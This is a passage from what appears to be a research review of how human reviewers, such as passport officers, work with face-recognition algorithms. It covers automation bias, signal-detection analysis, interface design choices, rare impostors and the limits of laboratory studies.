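| 92.9% | Participants did not know it | 74.3% | 81.2% |
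| 90.5% | Machine erred on pairs people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | Machine erred on pairs people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| 54.8% | Participants knew the machine's accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Participants did not know it | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Every machine that was more than 90% accurate improved people's results by about 7 to 10 percentage points, but every group still did worse than its machine. In the first experiment, d′ rose from 1.67 to 2.34, while the machine alone had a d′ of 3.96. This fits with the finding that labels move the cut-off. After any one label, the change is in c, but when labels are usually right, they usually move the cut-off in the right direction, which raises d′ over the whole test. The average c does not change because the shifts after "same" and "different" labels cancel out.

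Signal detection theory also shows how large the shift should be. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1.6 and no leaning, and that the pairs that fool the machine are no harder for the reviewer than the rest. Suppose also that half the pairs show the same person. If the machine is right on a share *p* of the pairs, the reviewer will be right most often by moving the cut-off by

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / d′

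in the direction of the machine's answer. For a machine with 97.6% accuracy, this comes to 2.3, in the same units as c. The table shows what happens to 1,000 pairs, of which the machine gets 24 wrong.

| Shift in the reviewer's cut-off | Machine errors corrected | Right answers overruled | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the machine) | 19 | 207 | 212 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 112 | 120 |
| 2.3 (most accurate) | 2 | 1 | 23 |
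| Always accepts the machine's answer | 0 | 0 | 24 |

A shift of 0.4 improves this reviewer's accuracy by about nine percentage points, close to what the participants gained. The participants seem to have given the machine's answers far too little weight. This is consistent with Bartlett and colleagues' reanalysis of these experiments, which also found inefficiency. Phillips and colleagues point out that people sometimes overrule a machine's correct decisions even when they know it is generally more accurate.

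But a reviewer who gave the machine's answers the right weight would be as accurate as possible overall and still correct only two of its 24 errors, which is hardly a check. To catch most of the errors, the same reviewer would have to rely mostly on their own judgement, and so would overrule more than 100 correct answers. An agency might accept that if letting an impostor through were much worse than delaying an honest traveller. Otherwise it needs reviewers who are better at telling faces apart.

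The calculation also assumes that people find the pairs the machine gets wrong no harder than other pairs. Carragher and Hancock found that this is only partly true. As the algorithm's similarity score rose, people's accuracy rose on same-person pairs (correlation 0.56) and fell on different-person pairs, though this second correlation was much weaker (−0.27). People may therefore be more useful for catching false matches than for correcting missed matches.

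However, people often missed even easy errors. In one of the experiments, the machine's mistakes were all on pairs that at least 89% of people judged correctly without help. Participants working with the machine were right on 82.9% of all pairs. They would have been right on more than 99% if they had corrected those mistakes as often as people judged the same pairs correctly without help, and accepted the machine's other answers.

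### Telling a good machine from a bad one

The machine with 54.8% accuracy neither helped nor clearly harmed anyone in these experiments, even when the researchers had said only that it would be right on "most" trials. So participants had apparently noticed that its answers were poor. People can probably notice poor answers only when they can judge many of the pairs themselves.

In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) varied how hard the faces were to match and how accurate the machine was. Their 320 participants each judged 30 pairs of faces, drawn from either a normal or a hard set. They answered before seeing the machine's suggestion and could then change their answers. The table shows their accuracy before and after they saw the suggestions.

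| Accuracy of machine alone | Normal pairs: before | Normal pairs: after | Hard pairs: before | Hard pairs: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| 50% | 69% | 66% | 55% | 56% |
| 5% | 64% | 61% | 54% | 38% |

On normal pairs, people mostly resisted a machine that was right only 5% of the time. On hard pairs, the same machine lowered their accuracy by 16 points, more than twice what the good machine added. Each figure comes from only 20 people, so the smaller changes mean little, but a 16-point drop is hard to dismiss. No agency would knowingly use such a machine, but the result matters because a generally good system can still fail on a particular kind of photograph, and the reviewer may be unable to tell.

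The participants' opinions of the machines showed the same pattern. Those who had judged normal pairs found the more accurate machines more useful, while those who had judged hard pairs rated good and bad machines much more alike. Reviewers' satisfaction with a system is therefore weak evidence that it works on difficult images, where they most need help. Answering first did not solve the problem either, since people with the 95% accurate machine still finished at 80% accuracy on normal pairs.

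Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also tested machines whose accuracy changed during the task. One fell from 95% to 50% and then to 5%. On normal pairs, participants who received no warning ended up 4 points less accurate than their own first answers, while those who knew when the machine had changed ended up 1 point less accurate. The researchers conclude that early success creates automation bias and that a simple notice can prevent it. Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment makes it plausible that early success creates the bias. The evidence that a notice prevents it is thin, since the groups differed by about one pair in 30 per person.

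### The people who match or beat the machine

Individual results vary widely around the average. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), 160 members of the public judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with a machine that was right 95% of the time. Their average accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the machine. But 37 people matched the machine's 95% and another 37 beat it, including 15 who got every pair right.

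Only eight of the 37 people who matched the machine's accuracy accepted all its answers. Another eight corrected both of its errors but overruled two right answers. Judging by the reported averages, participants overall corrected about 1.1 of the machine's two errors and overruled about 2.6 of its 38 right answers. About three quarters of the final mistakes therefore came from overruling the machine when it was right, and automation bias accounted for only a minority.

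A reviewer raises overall accuracy only by correcting more errors than they introduce, which becomes harder as machines improve. If a machine errs once in 1,000 pairs and the reviewer catches 80% of its errors, the reviewer must overrule fewer than one in about 1,250 right answers to improve accuracy. Participants in the 2024 experiment overruled about one in 15. Reviewers at work might overrule the machine less often if they knew how rarely it erred, but they might also stop looking for errors.

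The participants who at least matched the machine were better at the task to begin with, averaging 85.7% alone against 79.2% for the rest. They also tended to trust the machine more. But trust made people worse at catching its mistakes. On the pairs the machine got wrong, people who trusted it and people who did not both averaged roughly 1.6 out of 2 without its answers. With its answers, those who trusted it averaged 1.06 and those who did not averaged 1.33. Trusting the machine still improved accuracy overall, because it was right far more often than wrong.

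It is unclear how many of the 15 perfect scorers had a special talent for working with a machine. Someone who is right 95% of the time will get 40 out of 40 about one time in eight. Working alone, the perfect scorers had done no better than the people who scored 97.5% with the machine. Three other participants had got everything right without help, and they scored 92.5%, 95% and 97.5% with the machine. Carragher and colleagues did not retest anyone, so some of the perfect scorers may just have been lucky.

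Some people can probably improve reliably on a machine of this accuracy, since skill at matching faces varies so much. Finding them would take repeated tests that include the machine's errors. Asking staff how good they are would not work, because participants' confidence in their own ability was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.09).

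## Choosing what the reviewer sees, when, and in which cases

An agency that cannot pick its reviewers for their talent can still show them more information, hide the machine's answer until they have given their own, or send them fewer cases. Any of these changes might raise accuracy by helping reviewers catch more of the machine's errors or by leading them to overrule fewer of its right answers. Only catching more errors makes review a better check on the machine. Overruling fewer right answers brings reviewers closer to the machine's own accuracy, which the agency could also get by using the machine without them.

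### Stating the machine's accuracy

Vendors advertise their algorithms' accuracy, and an agency could display the figure beside each answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested whether this matters. Their 94 student participants judged 192 pairs of male faces in four blocks, working alone in one of them. In the others they saw answers attributed to three algorithms, one with 95% accuracy, one with 70% and one with unknown accuracy. All the answers actually came from FaceNet, a freely available algorithm that was right on about 93% of the pairs.

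The algorithm's stated accuracy made little difference to participants' accuracy. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a typical participant would judge a typical pair correctly 92.2% of the time alone, 93.3% with the "70%" algorithm, 94.0% with the "95%" one and 94.1% with the one of unknown accuracy. The differences between the three algorithm conditions could be due to chance.

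The same model's estimates suggest a trade-off. When FaceNet was right, a typical participant was right 95% of the time under the "95%" label and 94% under the "70%" label. When FaceNet was wrong, the participant was right 73% of the time under the "95%" label and 79% under the "70%" label. Over 1,000 pairs, participants shown the "95%" label would overrule about nine fewer of FaceNet's right answers than those shown the "70%" label, but accept about five more of its errors. This estimate is uncertain because FaceNet was wrong on only 14 pairs.

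### Showing the similarity score

Reviewers could use a similarity score to decide which answers to doubt. FaceNet declares a match when its score, converted to a percentage, reaches about 60%, so a pair at 62% only just passes. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 75 people judged 160 pairs, half with only the word "match" or "mismatch" and half with the score as well. FaceNet's errors clustered around the cut-off, so a score near 60% was a useful sign that its answer might be wrong.

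Seeing the machine's scores raised participants' accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, but the gain came from pairs the machine got right. On pairs it got wrong, accuracy was slightly lower with the scores, though this could be chance. Participants also chose "definite" more often when they saw a score. Kokje and colleagues suggest that the score simply made people trust the machine's answer more.

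A score might work better without a verdict. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, people who saw only the score were as accurate as people who saw only the verdict, but the verdict made people lean towards "match" and left them overconfident on difficult pairs. The machine in that experiment made no mistakes, so it is unclear whether seeing a score alone helps people catch a machine's errors.

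### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

Reviewers who have not yet seen the machine's answer cannot be swayed by it, which is the argument for asking for their judgement first. In research, however, people usually see the machine's answer with the problem. Gomez and colleagues identified 131 sequences of interaction in the studies they reviewed. The machine's answer appeared together with the problem in 67 of them and after the person's own answer in 28.

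Several face-matching experiments have used the answer-first format without comparing it with the alternative. In Hua (2023), for example, 56 people judged each pair of faces, saw the machine's answer and judged again. Their accuracy improved, and viewing time (two, five or ten seconds) made no significant difference.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) directly compared showing people a face-matching system's answer before and after they gave their own. Each of the 86 participants judged 40 pairs of faces alone, 40 with FaceNet's answer on the screen from the start, and 40 by answering first. When they answered first, they saw FaceNet's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then keep or change their answer. FaceNet was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

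Participants who answered before seeing the machine's answer reached a final accuracy of 93.17%, just above the machine's. When participants saw the machine's answer from the start, their accuracy was 92.3%, as implied by the reported error rates. The difference between the two formats could be due to chance, but participants made different kinds of mistakes in each. The table converts the results to 1,000 pairs, of which the machine gets 75 wrong.

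| | Machine's answer shown at once | Person answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors caught | 54 | 47 |
| Machine errors accepted | 21 | 28 |
| Right answers overruled | 56 | 40 |
| Mistakes in all | 77 | 68 |

Answering first therefore let more of the machine's errors through, although the design is meant to let fewer through. Correlated errors were again a problem. In 19 of the 28 cases, the participant had independently made the same mistake as the machine, so the two agreed and no warning appeared.

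In the other nine cases, the participant was right at first and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. Participants kept their right answer 84% of the time when the machine wrongly contradicted them, but they also kept their wrong answer 41% of the time when the machine was right. With an algorithm much better than FaceNet, this reluctance to switch would cause more errors than it prevented.

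The difference in errors caught was too large to attribute to chance, but it depends on only nine wrongly labelled pairs. A border agency should at least not assume that hiding the machine's answer will make its officers a better safeguard.

### Practising with the system

Reviewers who know how accurate a machine is should be able to judge how far to follow it. Telling them its accuracy as a percentage does little to teach them this, but direct experience might do more. Estévez Almenzar's doctoral thesis, *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025), tested a short practice session. Participants judged ten pairs of faces without help, then saw a table of their own answers beside the machine's. For half of them, the table also gave the correct answers.

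Everyone then judged 30 pairs, answering each before seeing the machine's suggestion. The comparison groups without practice came from Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues' experiments with good and bad machines. The table shows accuracy on hard faces before and after people saw the suggestions.

| Practice session | With a 95% accurate machine | With a 5% accurate machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% → 65% | 54% → 38% |
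| Correct answers hidden | 59% → 66% | 59% → 47% |
| Correct answers shown | 62% → 76% | 53% → 49% |

Practice with the correct answers doubled the benefit of the good machine, from 7 points to 14, and cut the harm from the bad one from 16 points to 4. The larger benefit must have come from following the good machine more. Catching its errors cannot raise the score in this format, because a participant who rejects a wrong suggestion keeps an answer that was already right. Participants seem to have learned from practice how much to trust each machine overall, but there is no evidence that it helped them recognise individual mistakes.

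Without the correct answers, a participant who disagrees with the machine on four pairs out of ten cannot tell which of them was wrong. Practice without the answers did not help participants use the good machine on hard faces. On easier faces it may have been harmful, because the bad machine lowered accuracy by 13 points after such practice, compared with 3 points after none. Even practice with the answers had no clear benefit on easier faces. After it, the good machine raised accuracy by 4 points, compared with 9 points without practice, although the practised group also started from a higher level.

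Each figure comes from only 20 people. Individual scores varied so much that an average could easily be 10 points too high or too low. The groups without practice also took part in an earlier experiment, so they may have differed in other ways.

Ten pairs are enough to distinguish a machine that is nearly always right from one that is nearly always wrong, but agencies rarely have to choose between two such machines. A machine with 85% accuracy will judge all ten pairs correctly about one time in five. An algorithm at a passport gate may err so rarely that officers would see no errors in a whole day of practice unless the trainers deliberately included some.

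### Announcing that the machine has changed

What reviewers learn in practice can go out of date when the agency updates its software or replaces its cameras. The thesis also gives fuller results on notifying reviewers of such changes, an approach that showed some promise with a machine that got steadily worse. Besides that machine, Estévez Almenzar tested one that improved from 5% accuracy to 50% and then 95%, and one that fell from 95% to 5% for the middle third of the task and then recovered. Some participants learned at the start that they would use three systems, and they received a message each time the next one took over. The message did not say whether the new system was better or worse.

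The 3-point benefit of notices with the declining machine on easy faces was the largest of six comparisons. These tested each of the three machines with easy and hard faces. In the other five, notices changed the result by 2 points or less. With the machine that failed temporarily, people judging hard faces improved slightly more without notices than with them. Each group again had 20 people, so all these differences could be noise.

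If notices help, it is probably because they make people follow a failing machine less. They cost almost nothing, so an agency may as well send one with every update. But the agency can announce only the changes it knows about. If someone moves a lamp and the photographs at one kiosk get worse, reviewers may be relying on a less accurate machine without anyone noticing.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

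All the designs so far have a person look at every pair. An agency could instead let the machine settle the cases it is sure about and send the rest to reviewers. Estévez Almenzar tested a rule of this kind with two algorithms, each of which gave every pair a score between 0 and 1. The rule works as follows:

1. Average the two scores, and answer "same" if the result is above 0.5 and "different" if it is below.
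2. Measure the machine's certainty by how far the average lies from 0.5. A pair at 0.52 is doubtful, while a pair at 0.97 is close to certain.
3. Sort the pairs from least to most certain, and move those on which the two algorithms disagree to the front of the queue.
4. Have reviewers work through the queue until their time runs out, replacing the machine's answers with their own.
5. Let the machine's answer stand for all the remaining pairs.

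The two algorithms together were right on 93.5% of pairs. Reviewing the first 10% of the queue raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points and corrected 148 errors. The same amount of reviewing without the rule would have corrected only 27. Unlike the other gains described so far, this one came from catching the machine's mistakes.

Of the 148 corrected errors, 98 were false matches. People wrongly accepted only 6 of the machine's 126 false matches. They were worse at recognising two photographs of the same person, and got about 30% of those pairs wrong. Disagreement between the algorithms was a useful signal because people found same-person pairs easier when only one algorithm had missed them.

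However, the thesis calculated this gain without testing it on a live queue. It used judgements that people had made without seeing the machine's answers, and each "human" answer was the average of three people's, so an agency with one reviewer per case should expect a smaller gain. People also judged all 363 of the machine's errors but only a sample of 180 pairs it had got right, so the study is a less reliable guide to how often reviewers would overturn a correct answer. The machine was wrong on 6.5% of pairs, which left far more errors to correct than the best current algorithms leave on good photographs.

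The rule's main weakness is that no one reviews the machine's confident errors. In 1,000 pairs, this machine makes about 65 errors, and reviewing the doubtful tenth of pairs leaves about 35. Reviewers saw some of these and failed to correct them, but others, such as a high-scoring impostor, would never reach an officer. Moving the threshold does not remove the problem, because the false matches that pass a strict threshold are also the hardest for people to spot, as Edakoth and colleagues found.

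An agency could add a random sample of confident cases to the queue. With enough cases, it could estimate how many confident errors it is missing. It would not catch many of them, because reviewing 1% of the confident cases finds at most about 1% of the errors among them.

The agency must also decide whether to show reviewers the machine's answers in doubtful cases, where those answers are most likely to be wrong. Two studies of other tasks suggest caution. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI system had low confidence, 76 of which it answered wrongly. Showing people the system's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions it got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

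*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a better option for fact-checking, again using cases on which the AI had low confidence. Showing people the evidence the AI had gathered, but not its conclusion, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it. Fuller help was more useful when the AI was right but more harmful when it was wrong, and it brought no overall gain. For a passport officer, the nearest equivalent might be extra photographs of the passport holder without a verdict, although results from fact-checking may not apply to comparing faces.

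### Explaining the answer, or making reviewers ask for it

A system could also show why it reached its answer. For faces, the usual proposal is a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the score. *Found in Translation* (2025) points out that an algorithm may rely on textures and other features that people do not consider, and proposes explanations based on the areas of the face that people use. A coloured patch on a cheek shows the reviewer that this area affected the score, but not whether the two images show the same person.

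There is little direct evidence on whether such maps help. In their paper on when to show advice, Kokje and colleagues note a lack of user studies and cite a 2022 experiment by Boyd and colleagues on computer-generated faces. Seeing the AI's answer improved people's performance in that experiment, but seeing a saliency map did not.

Research on other tasks is also discouraging. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. It also cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations seldom help because they do not let people verify the answer. By that standard, "the left ears have different lobes" would be a better explanation than a coloured map, because the reviewer can look at the ears. Telling people the right answer after each case may matter here too, as the reanalysis by Berger and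 colleagues suggested.

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can rely on the machine. *Justified or Just Convincing?* reports that such methods make people rely less on wrong answers but don't make them better at telling when to rely on the machine. Kokje and colleagues found something similar in face matching when they hid FaceNet's answer until the participant pressed a key. The 80 participants asked for it on 26.5% of pairs. By not looking, they avoided some of FaceNet's errors but also missed right answers that would have corrected their own, and overall accuracy did not change.

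In a further experiment, 77 people always saw the machine's verdict but had to ask for the similarity score. They asked on 12% of pairs when the verdict was right and 20% when it was wrong. A request was therefore a weak sign of an error, as about 12% of the verdicts they queried were wrong, compared with 7.5% of all verdicts. When they asked for the score, they agreed with the machine less often and were less accurate on the pairs it had got right.

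The table compares the main choices. "Following" means people accepted more of the machine's right answers, and "catching" means they corrected more of its errors.

| Choice | Effect on accuracy | Source of any gain | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the machine's accuracy | No clear effect | None shown | Moderate: 94 people, but few machine errors |
| Add a similarity score to the verdict | Up 1.13 points | Following | Moderate: 75 people; two earlier studies found no overall gain |
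| Person answers first | Up 0.9 points, possibly chance | Following; fewer errors caught | Moderate: one direct comparison, 86 people |
| Practice with correct answers shown | Benefit of a good machine up from 7 to 14 points on hard faces | Following a good machine more and a bad one less | Weak: 20 people per group |
| Notices of changes | Up 3 points at best | Following a declining machine less | Weak: 20 people per group, mixed results |
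| Review only the least certain 10% | Up about 3 points from 93.5% | Catching | Moderate for the principle, weak for the size: no live test |
| Saliency maps and other explanations | No gain shown for faces | In other tasks, more agreement whether the machine is right or wrong | Weak for faces |
| Machine's answer only on request | No clear effect | Fewer errors accepted, but more right answers missed | Moderate: one experiment, 80 people |

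## What laboratory studies leave out

Most of the evidence on how people use a face-matching machine comes from volunteers judging photographs on a screen, often for less than half an hour. Estévez Almenzar lists several limits of the experiments in the thesis. The participants had no expertise in comparing faces. The scoring treated both kinds of error as equally bad, although their consequences usually differ. The study of which machine errors people can correct used only two algorithms, published in 2018 and 2019 and trained on the same collection of photographs. Other algorithms may fail on different faces.

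Estévez Almenzar calls for research on hybrid systems in border control and policing, where institutional norms, professional training and regulatory oversight may change how people use a machine. Researchers have added some features of these jobs to experiments, one or two at a time, and the results suggest the direction in which the usual experiments are biased. For other features, such as fear of blame, researchers have little more than plausible guesses.

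### Rare impostors

In most face-matching experiments, half the pairs show two different people. At a border, almost everyone presents their own passport. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, estimate that under 1% of travellers use someone else's, though no exact figure exists.

People who search X-ray images of luggage miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, tested for the same effect with pairs of face photographs taken 18 months apart on average. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that participants missed 25% of mismatches (pairs showing two different people) when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. The effect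 persisted when participants could correct their first answers, had to say how certain they were, or could look at the faces a second time, so haste is unlikely to be the main cause.

Signal detection theory offers a simple explanation. When impostors are rare, a doubtful pair is more likely to be an honest traveller with a bad photograph, so an observer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should need less likeness to answer "same". The best shift in the cut-off is

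ln(share of same-person pairs / share of different-person pairs) / d′

When an observer has a d′ of 1.6 and a tenth of pairs are mismatched, the shift is 1.37. It cuts the observer's mistakes from 212 to 85 per 1,000 pairs but raises the share of impostors accepted from 21% to 72%. If accuracy means the share of all answers that are right, the most accurate policy can therefore be one that misses most impostors.

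Papesh and Goldinger's participants moved their cut-off by about half as much, 0.67, assuming their ability stayed the same. In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, people accepted 21% of the closest lookalikes and recognised 67% of true matches. An equal shift would have raised those figures to about 45% and 87% respectively.

### Why some experiments found no effect

Other researchers did not find that people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. The table compares the main experiments.

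| Experiment | Mismatches in the rare condition | Feedback on answers | Effect of rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindemann and colleagues | 1 in 50 | None | No rise in missed mismatches |
| Papesh and Goldinger | 10% of pairs | After errors | Missed mismatches rose from 25% to nearly 50% |
| Weatherford and colleagues, with feedback | 10 in 100 | After errors or after every answer | More errors on the rarer kind of pair |
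| Weatherford and colleagues, without feedback | 10 in 100 | None | No clear effect on accuracy |
| Kokje and colleagues | 4 or 2 in 40 | None | No clear effect on accuracy, but a shift towards "same" |

Feedback explains part of the conflict. Participants who learn after each answer whether they were right soon notice that nearly all the pairs match. Without feedback, they may never realise that mismatches are rare, and so have no reason to move the cut-off. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion about other visual tasks in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They set out to reconcile the usual finding with an experiment in which rarity had the opposite effect, and concluded that the effect of rarity depends on feedback.

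But the comparison between feedback and no feedback is weaker than it looks. Weatherford and colleagues ran it twice, dividing 83 students and then 85 among nine conditions. With only about nine people in each condition, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the second of these experiments, which used the most varied photographs, the cut-off shifted towards "same" even without feedback.

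Bindemann and colleagues' design may also have hidden an effect. As Weatherford and colleagues describe it, everyone judged 49 pairs and then a final mismatch. By then, one group had seen 24 mismatches and the other had seen none. The final pair looked much alike, with an average similarity rating of 0.56, while the earlier mismatches averaged 0.20. People who had seen the earlier mismatches may have come to expect mismatches to be obvious, and so accepted the subtle one. The comparison also used only one answer from each person.

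Kokje and colleagues' study is the only one in the table that gave participants a machine's answers. Its 78 participants judged three blocks of 40 pairs, in which 50%, 10% or 5% were mismatches, and were not told these rates. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the blocks. However, the blocks used different faces, and the last two contained only four and two mismatches, so one hard pair could have changed the result considerably. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, because someone who answered "same" every time would score 95% in the last block. Participants showed almost no response bias in the balanced block but a considerable bias towards "same" in the other two.

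The experiments disagree more about accuracy than about the cut-off. People seem readier to answer "same" when mismatches are rare, at least once they notice the rarity. Experiments with very few mismatches cannot reliably measure how many more impostors this lets through.

Border officers already know that impostors are rare. Weatherford and colleagues point out that the feedback officers get is also one-sided. An officer who wrongly challenges an honest traveller soon finds out, because the traveller can produce other identification, but an officer who accepts an impostor usually never finds out. None of the experiments in the table gave feedback this one-sided, but it would probably push officers further towards answering "same". Experiments with balanced pairs therefore probably understate the share of impostors that officers miss and overstate how often they challenge honest people.

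It is less clear whether a machine makes this leaning worse. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, 16 of the 160 pairs were mismatches, and the researchers told participants roughly how rare they would be. People who saw the machine's verdicts leaned more strongly towards "same" than people who saw its scores, and this difference appeared within the first 40 pairs. But another 111 people judged the same pairs without a machine and leaned about as strongly as those who saw verdicts. The verdicts may therefore have added little to the leaning that rare mismatches cause anyway, while the scores reduced it.

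### Machines that rarely fail

Machine errors are also much rarer at work than in experiments. Suppose one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor and the software accepts one impostor in 100. Officers would then see one false match in every 100,000 travellers. Heathrow handled over 235,000 international travellers a day in July 2023, according to Kokje and colleagues, so there would be two or three false matches a day across the whole airport, and most officers would see none.

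An ordinary experiment cannot reproduce the rare errors of a good machine. If a machine erred on one pair in 1,000, researchers would need 100,000 judgements to observe 100 responses to an error. They usually raise the error rate instead, but people rely less on a machine that often fails. The machine in Fysh and Bindemann's experiments was wrong on a fifth of the pairs, which probably made their students more suspicious of it than an officer would be of a good passport gate. With a realistic machine, officers would probably overrule fewer correct answers than the students did and catch a smaller share of the errors.

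### Time pressure and long sessions

Participants in most experiments can look at each pair of faces for as long as they like, and typically take five or six seconds. Passport officers have reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per traveller (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*). In that time they may also have to check the document and ask questions.

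Hua and colleagues showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a machine that was 92.3% accurate, and could then change their own. Participants' accuracy before they saw the machine's answer can be calculated from the reported averages.

| Viewing time | Accuracy before the machine's answer | Accuracy after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
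| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The machine helped most when people had the least time, because they had made more mistakes on their own and changed their answers more often. A first attempt at the study used faces that turned out to be easier. It showed the same pattern, but its effects could have been due to chance.

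The greater reliance could also make people accept more of the machine's errors. On the pairs the machine got wrong, seeing its answer lowered accuracy by 44% of its starting level after two seconds of viewing and by 31% after ten. The difference could be due to chance, since the machine made only two errors at each viewing time. Hua and colleagues limited the errors to keep the machine useful, and they say a longer test is needed to settle the question.

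The faces had also disappeared by the time participants saw the machine's answer. An officer who disagrees with that answer can look at the traveller again, so the experiment may exaggerate how much time pressure makes officers follow the machine.

*Understanding face matching* reports that people get worse at spotting mismatches as a session goes on, while their accuracy on same-person pairs stays about the same. Time pressure, lack of sleep and a passport-style frame around one of the photographs also reduce accuracy on mismatches in particular. A short experiment with rested volunteers therefore probably overstates how many impostors an officer would catch late in a shift.

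Making a face-comparison task more realistic does not always make people less accurate. In *Queues, crowds, and angry mobs*, participants compared faces in a virtual airport where the waiting travellers formed an orderly queue, a crowd or an agitated crowd. The type of group made no difference to accuracy, and the statistical evidence favoured no effect by about 16 to 1. The virtual setting lacked some real pressures, such as the possibility of travellers complaining to a supervisor, but the result is a reason not to assume that laboratory studies always overestimate people's performance.

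### Professionals

The common objection that laboratory studies test amateurs has little support in the case of passport officers. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. In a separate comparison they did no better than students, and on a standard face-matching test they did no better than the general population. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to training or length of service.

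The evidence on whether professional experience helps is mixed. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* cites a study by Wirth and Carbon in which German passport officers outperformed novices, though officers who had served longer did worse. The paper also cites evidence that professionals, like amateurs, miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. Experience with candidate lists does not seem to help, according to *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*.

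Forensic examiners clearly outperformed students in the 2018 test by Phillips and colleagues. Super-recognisers also tend to do well, but *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* notes that researchers still disagree about how to identify them and do not know how much better than average they are. Experiments with the public therefore probably understate how well a specialist unit can perform, but give a reasonable idea of how well staff at an ordinary passport desk do.

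These studies measured how well professionals compare faces, not how they respond to a machine's answer. The experiments described so far that showed people a machine's answer all used students or members of the public. Professionals might catch more of the machine's errors because they take the task more seriously. They might also overrule more of its correct answers, since people who consider themselves experts sometimes trust their own judgement too much, as Kokje and colleagues note in their review of earlier research. The best way to find out would be to repeat the existing experiments with serving officers.

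### Poor images and changed faces

Laboratory photographs are often sharp, evenly lit and taken minutes apart, while a passport photograph can be ten years old. This makes laboratory tests too easy. When Weatherford and colleagues replaced same-day photographs with ones taken at least six months apart, people became worse at telling same-person pairs from mismatches, and the rarity of mismatches had a clearer effect on this ability.

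Police often have only video. In *Masked and elusive*, people matched a person in a video to a photograph with 74% accuracy when the whole face was visible in both, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 65% when only the photograph showed a masked face, 59% when only the video did, and 57% when both did.

Poor images also affect the machine, so the person's contribution may be no less valuable. The greater danger is that people rely more on the machine when it is less reliable. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* cites an experiment by Barragan and colleagues in which labels influenced people more when the faces were masked. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues found that people judging hard faces could not tell a good machine from a bad one. Experiments with clear photographs therefore probably overstate how well a reviewer would protect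 against the machine's errors on poor ones.

A live person can turn, speak and answer questions, which gives an officer information that a photograph lacks. The officers White and colleagues tested saw live faces and still made many errors, though the study does not show how they would have done with photographs of the same people.

### Errors with different costs

Estévez Almenzar paid participants a 30% bonus for getting more than 80% of their answers right, so wrongly accepting a mismatch cost them exactly as much as wrongly rejecting a match. At a border, one of these errors admits an impostor and the other delays an honest traveller. The formula for the best cut-off can take this into account. The shift towards "same" becomes

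ln[(share of same-person pairs × cost of rejecting one) / (share of different-person pairs × cost of accepting one)] / d′

If one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor and admitting an impostor is 999 times as bad as delaying an honest traveller, the rarity of impostors and the greater harm of admitting one cancel out, and the officer should not lean towards either answer. If admitting an impostor is only 100 times as bad, an officer with a d′ of 1.6 should lean far enough towards "same" to accept about 74% of impostors. An agency cannot judge whether its officers lean too far until it decides how many delays it would accept to stop one impostor.

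In *A criterion-placement theory of face matching*, Baker, Mondloch and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stabile and colleagues in which people became more cautious about answering "same" when accepting a mismatch carried a penalty. People who were worse at matching faces shifted their threshold for answering "same" further. But the stakes were virtual tickets or small amounts of money, and officers who know what an impostor might do may be more cautious.

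People also differ in how readily they judge two faces to be the same person. Baker and colleagues analysed data from 249 people who took the same two face-matching tests twice, a week apart. Those who leaned towards "same" in the first session tended to do so again in the second, and their leanings on the two tests were correlated at 0.59. Average results hide these differences. Two officers with equal ability and the same instructions may let through quite different numbers of impostors for as long as they do the job.

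Treating both kinds of error as equally serious could bias laboratory results in either direction. Fear of admitting an impostor would make officers more cautious than volunteers, while pressure to keep a queue moving would make them less cautious. In a police investigation, a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, so results from a border desk would not settle the question for police.

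### Features with little evidence

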